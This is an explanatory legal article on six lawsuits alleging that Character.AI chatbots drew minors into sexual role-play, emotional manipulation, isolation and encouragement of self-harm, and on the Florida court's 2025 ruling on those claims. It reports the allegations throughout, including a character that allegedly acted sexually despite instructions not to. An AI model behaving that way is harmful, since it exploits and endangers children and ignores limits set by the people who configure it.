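# Allegations of sexualized chatbot interactions with minors in Matthew Bergman's Character.AI lawsuits

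## The lawsuits and what they allege about sexual role-play

Character.AI is a chatbot app on which people talk by text or voice with AI-generated characters. Between October 2024 and December 2025, the American lawyer Matthew Bergman and his co-counsel brought six federal lawsuits against the app's maker, Character Technologies, for the families of seven children. The families allege dependence on the app, self-harm and, in two cases, death by suicide. In all six suits they also allege sexual role-play, a general term for sexualized exchanges between chatbots and minors.

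Every account of what a chatbot did to a child remains an allegation, because no court has decided whether any of them is true. A judge ruled in May 2025 on whether the first case could go forward, and settlements followed in 2026 before any trial. Fortune (2026) reported no admission of liability in the settlement filings.

### Bergman's firm and the app

In *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, Bergman (2026) described to a Senate committee his 25 years of product liability work, mostly for veterans and retired construction workers with lung cancer and other illnesses from toxic exposure. He founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in November 2021, after whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about social media's effects on children. The firm set out to treat apps as defective products. Bergman says nearly every earlier attempt to sue social media companies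 failed because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. A claim about how a company built its own app stood a better chance. Chatbots fit that approach rather well, because the company's own model writes the replies.

The Tech Justice Law Project was co-counsel with Bergman's firm in the first two suits. Its director, Meetali Jain, first heard from the Florida mother Megan Garcia in May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). The law firm McKool Smith worked with Bergman's firm on the three September 2025 suits.

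Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, launched Character.AI in September 2022. Both are defendants, and so is Google, which rehired them in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology. Google denies any part in designing or managing the app.

The app offers ready-made characters and lets users make their own. To make one, a user supplies a name, a short description, an opening greeting and, optionally, a longer "definition" that often contains sample dialogue. The user can keep the character private or share it. In her complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia alleges that the greeting is the only line the creator actually writes. The company's language model generates everything after it, with the creator's text as context. Her lawyers conclude that the company controls every character, whoever made it.

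A.F., the mother of one of the Texas children, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that Apple's app store rated Character.AI 12 and over when her son downloaded it in 2023. The rating rose to 17 and over in July 2024, but the Texas families allege that even then the company did nothing to verify the ages users gave. The company's own minimum age is 13. A spokesperson told CBS News in December 2024 that users report their own age and that the site has tools to stop someone who fails the age question from trying again. Those tools do not stop a child who gives a false age on the first try.

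### The six suits

Garcia filed first, on October 22, 2024, in the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. She alleges that chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play in the months before his death, and that the company built a sexualized product and knowingly marketed it to children.

Two Texas families sued together in the Eastern District of Texas on December 9, 2024. Their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), concerns J.F., a 17-year-old boy, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl. J.F.'s mother alleges that chatbots exposed him to sexual exploitation and encouraged self-harm and violence against his parents. B.R.'s parent alleges that she had repeated sexualized interactions that were inappropriate for her age and affected her behavior. She was nine when she first used the app, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*,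 an NPR story.

Three more suits followed on September 15 and 16, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) dates them. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) described all three in a press release:

- The parents of Juliana Peralta, in the suit of the Montoya and Peralta families, filed in the District of Colorado. Juliana died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. Her parents allege sexually explicit conversations with chatbots that also manipulated her and isolated her from family and friends.
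- The parents of "T.S.", a girl of 13, filed in the same court. They had blocked internet and app access on her phone, which she needed for a medical condition, and vetted each app she asked for. In August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI, and they allege obscene conversations that left her isolated and confused.
- The mother of "Nina", who is 15, filed in the Northern District of New York. She alleges sexual role-play and emotional manipulation. Nina attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app in late 2024, and survived.

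Bergman's firm also represents the mother in the sixth suit, which she filed in federal court in Norfolk, Virginia, on December 19, 2025. The Independent's *Mom sues Character.AI* reported her allegation that chatbots posing as celebrities drew her 11-year-old son, called A.W. in the filings, into sexual role-play. She believes it went on for a week or two at most. She says he became angry and withdrawn, and he now sees a therapist. She is suing for negligence and strict liability, according to Law360's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025).

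Sexualized chatbot interactions are the main injury alleged in the cases of B.R., T.S. and A.W. For Sewell, Juliana, Nina and J.F., they are one part of a longer account of dependence, isolation, and suicide or self-harm. Of the eight headings about J.F. in the Texas complaint's table of contents, one concerns sexual exploitation, and the others cover such matters as self-harm, estrangement from his parents and his church, and violence. A.F. gave the subject roughly the same weight in her Senate testimony, where she described panic attacks, a loss of 20 pounds, psychiatric hospitalizations and a stay in residential treatment.

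The families would have had to prove different things. Garcia would have had to connect the app to her son's death, and the sexual exchanges mattered partly because they helped explain his attachment to the app. A.W.'s mother would have had to show that a short period of sexual role-play was enough by itself to injure a child. Garcia's is the only case in which a judge ruled on the legal theories.

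### Bergman's comparison with an adult offender

Bergman argues publicly that people would immediately recognize these exchanges as abuse if an adult had sent the messages. Speaking to ABC News about the Texas case, he said that if the chatbot were a real person, "that person would be in jail" (Good Morning America, *AI chatbot dangers*, 2025). He told The Independent that real people who behaved like the chatbots in the Virginia case would be breaking state and federal laws against grooming children online. The comparison dates to Garcia's suit, whose press release, Tech Justice Law's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, described conversations that "would constitute abuse if initiated by a human adult." Juliana's parents likewise pleaded that the exchanges would in any other circumstance have led to a criminal investigation, according to Hadas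 Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer* for CNN.

The comparison with a human groomer is persuasive about the child's experience, since a 13-year-old reads the same words whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. It is weaker about the chatbot, because criminal grooming laws generally concern a person who knows or intends something, and a chatbot can't be prosecuted. To hold the company responsible, the families had to turn the comparison into a civil claim.

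### The legal claims in plain terms

The lawsuits rely on three main legal theories. One is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The defect may be in the design, which a plaintiff usually shows by pointing to a feasible safer one, or in a failure to warn users or parents of a danger. The first two complaints allege both kinds of defect and assert that the company could have made the app much safer for minors at little extra cost.

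To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care and caused harm by breaching it. The families argue that the company took on a special responsibility toward minors by aiming the app at them.

In a negligence case, a jury ordinarily decides what reasonable care required. Under negligence per se, a form of negligence, breaking a statute can show a lack of care if the statute sets the standard and exists to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Garcia based this claim on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, which is where Bergman's comparison appears in the pleadings. The Texas families cited such laws too, along with others, such as those on providing mental health services without a license. The complaints also include claims such as deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

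The judge in Garcia partly granted and partly denied a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end claims at the start of a case. In deciding such a motion, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether the law would provide a remedy for them. A claim that survives can still fail later if the facts turn out otherwise, so the ruling is not evidence of what any chatbot wrote.

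### Chat logs and test accounts

The families' evidence was mostly the children's own conversations with the chatbots. Parents found them on phones, in Garcia's case after her son's death, and the lawyers put screenshots into the complaints. The lawyers also relied on tests. Garcia's complaint describes a "Test User 1" who opened an account in June 2024 and gave an age of 13. Her lawyers wanted to show that the people who create characters do not really control them, and they allege that a character instructed not to act sexually toward users could do so anyway. In the Texas complaint, the lawyers also cite testing to argue that chatbots consistently broke the company's own terms of service.

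A chat log records what one child saw. It can show how long the sexual exchanges went on, who started them, and what else the child was confiding at the time. Without a log, a family could hardly connect the app to an injury. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, and lawyers choose which passages to reproduce, so a passage read out of context can mislead.

A test account gives better control because the tester can record every step and somebody else can try to repeat it. That makes it useful evidence about the app's design, specifically what an account registered to a 13-year-old could receive, but it cannot establish what any particular child received. Testers preparing a lawsuit know what they are looking for and may steer toward it. Testing with Test User 1 also began more than three months after Sewell's death, and the app may have changed by then. The model's output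 is partly random, as Garcia's own complaint explains, so a few tests reveal little about how often a child would encounter the same content.

The company's records would probably have been the most complete source. Garcia's lawyers stress that a character's creator cannot see other users' conversations with it, but the company can. The cases ended before a jury could compare those records with the families' screenshots.

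### The company's answer and its later limits on minors

Character.AI disputed who wrote the most sexually graphic messages in the Garcia logs. The app lets users edit a chatbot's replies. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said that an internal investigation had found several replies that Sewell had edited "to make them explicit", and that Sewell, not the chatbot, had written the most graphic ones (CBS News, *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*). If that is right, it undercuts the claim in Garcia's complaint that the company's model generates everything after the greeting. But Ruoti did not deny that the chatbot produced other sexual messages. He also said that the app had protections on sexual content for all users, but that the experience was at that time the same at any age.

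The Texas lawyers addressed this objection in advance. Michigan Public reported that the app labels edited replies as "edited", and the lawyers said that none of the logs they cited had been edited. Their complaint also states that the plaintiffs did not edit the screenshots, but that concerns changes to the images, not replies a child rewrote inside the app. Only the statement about the logs answers an objection like Ruoti's, and it covers J.F. and B.R., not Sewell. Juliana's mother made a related claim to CBS News, saying that her daughter never initiated the sexual conversations. No court resolved whether the chats were edited or who initiated the sexual content.

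The company changed the app for minors in stages. It introduced new safeguards on the day Garcia sued, and the Texas families cite that timing as proof that it could easily have added safeguards earlier. In December 2024 it announced a separate language model for teenagers, meant to make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely. By September 2025 it also offered parents a feature called Parental Insights. Eight months after the company announced the teen model, T.S.'s parents discovered her use of the app. Her case may therefore concern the newer safeguards as well as the old ones, depending on when she used the app and what age she had given.

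In the fall of 2025, the company announced a much broader restriction that would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It said it wanted to set a precedent that "prioritizes teen safety", according to Fortune (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says minors could no longer have such conversations with the app's characters from November 25, 2025. But when The Independent asked about the Virginia suit, which was filed more than three weeks after that date, a company spokesperson said American minors would soon be blocked.

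## Sexual role-play as a design defect and as negligence

To hold Character Technologies liable for sexual role-play, the families had to find fault with the app as well as with what its chatbots said. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and expressions as defective products, so a claim about the chatbots' words alone would probably have failed early. Garcia's lawyers therefore alleged that the sexual exchanges resulted from choices the company made before Sewell opened the app.

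### From the words to the design

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) summarizes Garcia's October 2024 complaint count by count. Her strict liability and negligence claims for defective design rest on the same alleged flaws. One concerns the training data, the text from which the model learned. Garcia invokes "garbage in, garbage out", the programmers' saying that bad input gives bad output, and alleges that the company used datasets widely known to contain sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material. If so, the company should have expected sexual replies. But the allegation is about the datasets' reputation and does not address how much of that material the company removed before training.

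Garcia also objects to the chatbot's human-like design. Her lawyers cite the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a conversational program with human intelligence, named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum invented in 1964. They allege that the company knew minors were especially prone to it. That susceptibility would help explain why a boy might experience sexual role-play as part of a relationship and keep returning to it. They also allege that the design was flawed because users could not exclude indecent content.

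The harms that Garcia attributes to these flaws include exposure to child pornography and the sexual exploitation and solicitation of minors, as well as nonsexual harms such as the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy and the encouragement of suicide.

Her lawyers then list safer designs that the defendants allegedly chose not to use, including a mandatory subscription fee to keep children out, warnings inside the app, simple tools for reporting harm, parental controls, and a product without the human-like features. In a later brief, Garcia also faulted the lack of a filter for obscene material, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

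An age check that enforced the company's own minimum of 13 would have kept out B.R., who was nine when she started, and A.W., who was 11. It would have let Sewell in at 14, and the company's head of trust and safety said that users of all ages had the same experience at the time. It would have helped him only if the company had also closed the app to minors or given them a restricted version. A reporting tool works only if the child uses it, and a child attached to a character has little reason to. The filter is the most direct remedy, though it would have had to recognize sexual content in many forms.

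The company's decision in late 2025 to bar minors from open-ended chat suggests that an adults-only design was feasible. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that the product was defective, but may use it to show feasibility if the company disputes it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that advocates and litigants on the families' side doubted the limits would be enough.

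Garcia amended her complaint twice, on November 9, 2024 and July 1, 2025, and the court's May 2025 ruling concerns the first amended version. The design allegations the judge cited from that version match the theory of the original complaint. The second amendment added detail about the app's technical design and Google's alleged role, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). It does not seem to have changed the basic case. In a September 2025 brief about whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over Shazeer, Garcia's lawyers wrote that the new complaint repeated the allegations already before the court. The brief accompanies Garcia's *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

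### Whether the app is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. When Garcia sued, the University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Miller and Lennett that such cases would be hard to win because courts don't usually treat this kind of software as a product, though he thought courts should perhaps reconsider. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and Garcia replied that an app could have aspects of both.

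The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) started from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a scholarly summary of American injury law. Florida's Supreme Court adopted that section in 1976 as its rule on strict liability. Section 402A does not define "product" but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. In new situations, Florida's high court considers the purpose of strict liability and the decisions of other states. It had used that method to let injured bystanders recover under strict liability and to apply the rule to businesses that lease out defective goods. The judge therefore had some room to treat an app as a product.

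Several older cases pointed the other way. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media*, the plaintiffs blamed games, films and internet material for killings. Both courts held that the ideas in a work are not products, even if the disc or cartridge that carries them is. Courts have split over social media. A California state court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court there allowed product claims about particular features of social media platforms.

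The district court relied most on two Florida cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed the driver's app was distracting by design. A state trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal magistrate judge recommended letting product claims proceed against the dating app Grindr. The plaintiff objected to the company's own choices, such as forgoing age detection and showing the nearest users first, not to what users wrote to each other. Grindr contested the recommendation, and the parties ended the case before the district judge adopted it.

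The court therefore distinguished the app's design from its content. It treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

Neither precedent was binding, and neither fits very well. The crash did not depend on what the Lyft driver was reading. On Grindr, other people wrote the messages, so the messages were easy to separate from the company's design. Character Technologies' own model wrote the replies Sewell received, which makes it easier to blame the company for them but much harder to discuss the design apart from the words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, nevertheless treats Garcia as extending the design-centered reasoning of the social media cases to AI chatbots.

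### The distinction applied to sexual role-play

The judge treated the sexual nature of Sewell's conversations as a matter of content. The design issues she identified were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that interactions with characters may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that those interactions were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

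This link is the most important part of the argument for a family alleging sexual harm, because it lets the sexual exchanges stay in the case as the way a design defect injured a child, even though the family can't recover simply because the words were sexual. At trial, it would have been hard to prove that the exchanges were possible only because of a design defect. Sewell met the app's minimum age, so the lack of an age check did not by itself make them possible. The missing filter is a better explanation, since a working filter would have stopped them whatever his age.

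The distinction is also least clear for the filter. An age check works the same way whether a character is discussing algebra or sex. A filter has to examine the words, and a jury would have to look at what got through to find it inadequate. Garcia argued in her brief that adding age checks, fees and filtering would not change how the company offered any speech. That is plausible for age checks and fees, but the purpose of filtering is to change what the user receives.

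The judge's examples of design do not include training data, and the ruling leaves open whether it counts as design. The company chose the data, which suggests that it does, but Garcia objects to the data because it contained certain expressions.

The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component, the language model. Its analysis of that claim identified the model's human-like nature as the alleged defect and Sewell's death as the injury, and did not rely on sexual content.

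### Goldman's objections and the age-check ruling

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman rejects the whole approach and argues that product liability should be limited to physical goods. He calls the distinction between defects in an app and ideas in it illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that designing an app is a form of expression that the First Amendment should protect.

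For sexual role-play, the first of these criticisms is strong when applied to the filter and the human mannerisms, but weaker for age checks and reporting buttons, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. The distinction may therefore hold for only some features. Goldman's further point about expression would cover every feature, but it would also give developers a constitutional defense for almost any choice about software that communicates.

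Goldman separately argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because, as he reads the First Amendment, the government may not require one online, "until we hear otherwise". On June 27, 2025, five weeks after the Garcia ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires some websites to verify their users' ages, by six votes to three, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Court used a less strict test than it had in 2004, when it found a federal law on sexual material online likely unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains. The First Amendment therefore no longer bars all mandatory age checks online.

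*Paxton* still does not settle the matter for Character.AI. The Texas law covers commercial sites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. Garcia's allegations do not show that a general role-play app would meet that threshold. The Court's reasoning is also tied to sexual material. According to FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, the majority reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to access material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age. FIRE, a free speech group, thinks the decision was wrong.

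*Paxton* best supports a narrow remedy, an age check before a user can enter sexual role-play. It gives much less support to closing the entire app to minors, which would also cut them off from a great deal of lawful conversation. A product case also differs because a jury would decide afterwards whether the app should have had an age check, while Texas legislators wrote a definition that websites could read in advance.

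### The duty to take care

A negligence claim does not depend on whether the app is a product, but Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty. Under Florida law, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide. It can assume such a duty by taking custody and control of someone, as a hospital does with a patient it can supervise and restrain. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell. She relied instead on the company's control over the app, which she said targeted minors. The district court found that she had cited no authority for a duty on that basis.

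The court in Garcia's case accepted a more general duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew of the dangers, and by releasing the app they had created a risk they could control. They therefore owed a duty to reduce it or to ensure that people were adequately protected from it.

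This duty is broad, and Garcia did not have to show that the company had a special relationship with children. It also suits families whose main complaint is sexual role-play better than the custody theory, which comes from cases about people harming themselves. But those families would still have to show that sexual harm to minors in particular was foreseeable. In the September 2025 brief, Garcia's lawyers argued that Shazeer knew language models could generate sexually explicit messages and marketed the app to minors as young as 13 anyway. They cited Shazeer's own deposition, though redactions hide much of that testimony from the public.

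### The failure to warn

A missing warning leads to liability only if a warning would have made a difference. Florida courts reject failure-to-warn claims when the plaintiff did not read the warnings that came with a product or already knew the risk. The defendants argued that Garcia had not said she regularly monitored Sewell's technology, used parental restrictions or read software warnings.

The judge knew of no authority that required Garcia to plead a history of heeding warnings. It was enough for Garcia to say that she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for other help if she had known its dangers. That is a low standard, which suits this early stage. At trial, the defendants could have questioned her about whether she usually heeded warnings, which they said was missing from the complaint.

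Goldman asks whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. That depends on where the company put it. A message inside the app might have reached only Sewell, but a notice in the app store could have reached a parent deciding whether to allow the download. The store's age rating was a kind of warning, and until July 2024 it described the app as suitable from age 12. A parent who relied on that rating could say the company had told her the app was suitable for a 12-year-old when she needed to know that it was not.

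T.S.'s parents would have found the defendants' argument easier to answer. They vetted each app she asked for, so they could point to a habit of heeding warnings. But if they had never approved Character.AI, a warning would have made no difference, because they had already refused it.

### The same defects in the later suits

The Texas lawyers reused much of Garcia's theory. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) has the Florida case number on its first page, apparently left over from Garcia's complaint. They again plead "garbage in, garbage out" and list sexual solicitation among the harms. The alternative designs matter more in Texas because a plaintiff in a design defect case there must generally prove that a safer design existed, which Florida's Supreme Court does not require.

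Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes the three September 2025 suits as blaming the companies for a suicide, a suicide attempt and other harm to minors. Juliana's parents were in much the same position as Garcia, because their daughter died in November 2023, before the company introduced its teen model or parental tools. If T.S. used the app mainly in 2025, when these safeguards were in place, her parents would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which requires more detailed evidence about how the app worked at the time.

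The type of injury could also have mattered. Privacy World's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024) explains that product liability generally concerns defective products that cause physical harm to people or property. Sewell's death clearly fits that description, and J.F.'s alleged self-harm probably does. A.W.'s mother describes psychological harm, so to win on strict liability she might have had to persuade a court that such an injury alone was enough, a question that Garcia's case did not raise.

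## The claim based on the sexual abuse of a minor

One count in Garcia's complaint, "Negligence per se (sexual abuse and sexual solicitation)", turns Bergman's comparison with an adult offender into a legal claim. Her lawyers allege that Character Technologies broke criminal laws that protect children and was therefore negligent. No prosecutor had charged the company, and the claim did not require criminal charges.

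### How a criminal law can set the standard of care

Under negligence per se, a statute sets the standard of care in place of the jurors' own judgment. Under the jury instruction quoted in *Eckelbarger v. Frank*, a 1999 Florida appeal about a local ordinance, jurors first decide whether the defendant violated the law. If so, the defendant was negligent, and they then decide whether that negligence was a legal cause of the injury. Jurors need only find a violation more likely than not, so no criminal conviction is required, and a verdict for the plaintiff would not make the company guilty of a crime.

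Only some laws can be used this way. In the leading Florida case, *DeJesus v. Seaboard Coast Line Railroad Company* (1973), the state's Supreme Court held that violating a statute is negligence per se if the statute imposes a duty to protect a particular class of people from a particular type of injury. The plaintiff must belong to that class and have suffered that type of injury, and the violation must have caused it. The law in that case required railroads to protect people in cars from hitting unlighted trains that blocked the road at night. Violating other kinds of law, such as traffic rules, is only evidence of negligence.

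Garcia's original complaint follows this test closely. Her lawyers pleaded that Sewell, a vulnerable minor, belonged to the class such laws protect, and that solicitation, exploitation and abuse were the harms they are meant to prevent. They alleged that the company violated these laws by knowingly designing a sexualized product that would deceive minors and engage in explicit acts with them. They also alleged that the company knew about the harm but thought effective safety measures would cost too much.

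The protected class would have been easy to establish, but the type of injury would have been harder because Garcia was suing mainly over a death. A law against sexual acts in front of children is meant to prevent sexual exploitation, and the company could have argued that suicide is a different kind of harm. Garcia's lawyers would have had to treat the exploitation as an injury in itself or persuade a jury that it led to the death. A family whose main complaint is sexual role-play would not have had this problem.

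In the railroad case, the court allowed the defendant to argue that the injured person had also been careless. Character Technologies could have tried the same argument about Sewell, who it says rewrote some of the chatbot's replies. But the Florida court also recognized a stricter group of laws, which protect people who cannot protect themselves, and gave a ban on selling firearms to minors as its example. Garcia could have replied that a law against the sexual exploitation of children belongs in that group.

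In the original complaint, this count names only Character Technologies as a defendant and cites Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act as one example of the laws allegedly broken. The amended complaint apparently extended the count to more defendants. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Garcia alleged that "Defendants", in the plural, had violated one subsection of the Act, section 847.0135(5)(a). The judge did not specify which defendants this included. The founders argued separately that no negligence claim could succeed against them because Garcia had not said that they took part in the negligent conduct. The judge answered that if the court had jurisdiction over them at all, it would be because the company's acts counted as theirs.

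### Section 847.0135(5)(a), element by element

The Florida Senate's *Chapter 847 Obscenity* (2023) contains the official text. Subsection (5)(a) makes it a felony to perform certain sexual acts live over an online service when a child under 16 is watching. Two of the acts it lists involve the offender's own body. The third item covers any other intentional sexual act without physical contact with the victim, including "the simulation of any act involving sexual activity", the phrase Garcia relied on. The legislature last amended the section in 2009, before Character.AI existed.

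The chapter defines "person" to include corporations, so the company is not exempt because it is a business. The definition does not mention software, so Garcia had to treat the company as the one that committed the act, on the theory that its engineers built the model that wrote the replies. The company could have answered that building a program is different from performing everything the program later does. The penalties are also awkward to apply to a business because they depend on whether the offender is 18 or older.

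The offender must act intentionally, which would probably have been the hardest element to prove. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the company knowingly designed a sexualized product. But a company can intend to release a chatbot capable of sexual role-play without intending any particular exchange, and no employee is alleged to have written the messages to Sewell. Law360 quotes her lawyers as accusing developers of launching products "with knowledge of potential dangers". If true, that is good evidence of negligence, but it doesn't show that the company meant a sexual act to take place in front of a child.

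Some of the families' other evidence weakens the case for intent. The Texas lawyers cited tests to show that the chatbots consistently broke the company's own terms of service. The chatbots may have been badly designed, but the terms suggest that the company didn't want them to behave this way. The lawyers could reply that the company kept the app running after it learned how the chatbots behaved, and that tolerating a known result eventually amounts to choosing it. A jury might have accepted this argument, depending on what the company's internal records showed.

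A related difficulty is that Sewell helped set up the exchanges. In a September 2025 brief attached to Garcia's Senate testimony, her lawyers wrote that Sewell had created characters that produced sexually explicit exchanges. They maintain that the company controls every character, whoever made it, but a defendant could still argue that the user, not the company, chose the scene.

To show simulation of sexual activity, Garcia pointed to written sexual role-play between Sewell and several characters. Whether words can "simulate" a sexual act depends on the statute's meaning, and the chapter's definitions favor the company. They define "simulated" as an explicit depiction that creates the appearance of sexual conduct and shows uncovered parts of the body, and text doesn't show the body in that sense. Garcia's lawyers could have pointed out that subsection (5)(a) uses the noun "simulation",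 which the chapter does not define, and that the subsection's list of acts is expressly incomplete.

The wording of the rest of the chapter counts against that reply. The chapter's definition of material "harmful to minors" covers any "description" of sexual conduct, and its ban on giving minors obscene material extends to written stories. The legislature evidently knew how to cover the written word, but it used different language in subsection (5)(a). The subsection also requires a sexual act, of which simulation is one example. A shortened quotation in the court's ruling omits that requirement, which makes the offense look slightly broader than it is.

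**Live transmission online.** Sewell and the characters exchanged messages over the internet in real time. The app displayed an ellipsis while a reply was on its way, as if somebody were typing. The company could have argued that "live" refers to a performance the child watches as it happens, as on a webcam, and that a chatbot's message is already finished when it appears on the screen. Either reading is plausible.

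**Knowledge of the viewer.** It is enough that the offender knew, had reason to believe, or should have known that the viewer was under 16. The "should have known" standard is close to ordinary negligence and suits Garcia's case well. The company accepted users from the age of 13, and the app stores rated the app as suitable from 12. Garcia also said that Sewell had identified himself as a minor. The standard leaves the company little room to argue that it knew it had young users in general but not that one of them was reading a particular message, especially because it did not verify ages.

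The claim required the victim to be under 16, and nobody could seriously have disputed that Sewell was. He was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023 and still 14 when he died the following February.

Subsection (6) of the same Act covers businesses that run online services, but it would have helped Garcia even less. An operator commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $2,000, if it knowingly permits a subscriber to use the service for one of these offenses. Sewell was the subscriber and the alleged victim, and the chatbot was not a subscriber.

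Garcia told senators that an adult who had sent her son the same messages "would be in prison". She may be right, but the comparison is weaker under the Florida statute, because subsection (3) is a more natural charge against an adult than subsection (5)(a). Subsection (3) makes it a felony to use an online service to lure a child into unlawful sexual conduct, which words alone can do. Under subsection (5)(a), a prosecutor would face the same argument about whether text can simulate a sexual act. Garcia's lawyers may have chosen simulation over solicitation because a chatbot has no body and cannot meet a child.

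The chapter also gives some exploited children an express right to sue, with damages of at least $150,000, but only when someone used the abuse to produce child pornography. The company could have argued that legislators considered civil suits and chose to limit them. Garcia would have answered that negligence per se is an older, judge-made rule that doesn't require a statute to grant a right to sue.

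### What the court decided

The judge dealt with this count in about a page of a 49-page order. The company had argued that Garcia alleged no facts amounting to simulated sexual activity over the internet. The judge noted that the amended complaint highlighted several sexual interactions. She wrote that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" (assertions without supporting argument) on whether those interactions simulated sexual activity. She held that Garcia had sufficiently stated a claim.

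The holding is narrow. The judge did not decide that text role-play falls under the statute or that a company can form the required intent through a chatbot, and she did not find that anyone had abused Sewell. In her summary of the company's argument, the company did not raise intent.

It is also an odd way to resolve the point, because whether the word "simulation" can cover text is largely a legal question. A judge could answer it by reading the chapter's definitions, which the order does not mention. But the company was asking the court to end the claim and had not explained why the statute excluded text, so letting the claim continue was defensible. The ruling still gives other families very little to rely on, because a defendant that briefed the definitions properly could get a different result, even from the same judge.

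Goldman sees "countless problems" with the claim and names three. The first is how the defendants could have had the state of mind that the statute requires. The second is whether a text conversation can be simulated sex. The third is that the First Amendment protects some non-obscene material even when the reader is a minor. This last argument belongs with the company's wider free speech defense. Goldman thinks the judge rushed past all three problems and left them for summary judgment, a later stage when the court considers the evidence and can end a claim before trial.

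Goldman's first two objections are persuasive, though the one about state of mind needs a qualification. The statute requires intent for the act but only reason to know the viewer's age, and Garcia had a good case on age. Goldman understates the objection about text by phrasing it as a question and not citing the chapter's definition.

### The failed claim for emotional distress

Garcia also sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, that claim requires intentional or reckless conduct that is extreme and outrageous and causes the plaintiff severe distress. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim without permission to amend. It was the only claim against the remaining defendants that failed on its merits.

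The judge gave two reasons. The first was that nothing Garcia alleged was outrageous in the legal sense. Following her own 2014 ruling, the judge wrote that outrageous conduct typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through his phone or other devices. She also cited a 2005 federal appeals decision, *Koutsouradis v. Delta Air Lines*, which held that obscene and sexually explicit comments are not enough under Florida law. The passage she quoted does not mention children. It is not obvious that a rule about sexual remarks in general should settle a case about a 14-year-old, and Garcia could have raised that point on appeal.

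The second reason was that the conduct was directed at Sewell, and Garcia, his mother, was not present. Florida courts let family members recover damages for witnessing outrageous conduct toward a relative, but not for learning about it afterwards. In *M.M. v. M.P.S.* (1989), a state appeals court rejected a claim by parents who learned that their daughter had been sexually abused, because they had not been there when it happened. Garcia had little chance of recovering damages when even parents in a case of physical abuse could not.

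Goldman calls this dismissal a "tiny victory" for the defense and wishes the judge had explained why the conduct was not outrageous. He also questions why the judge distinguished Garcia from her son when Garcia was suing for his estate. The original complaint supports both sides. In the emotional distress count, Garcia's lawyers described the distress of a mother who had lost her firstborn. In a separate claim on behalf of the estate, they listed the infliction of emotional distress among the wrongs committed against Sewell. A claim for Sewell's own distress would still fail if the conduct was not outrageous, but it would not fail because of the distinction between Garcia and her son.

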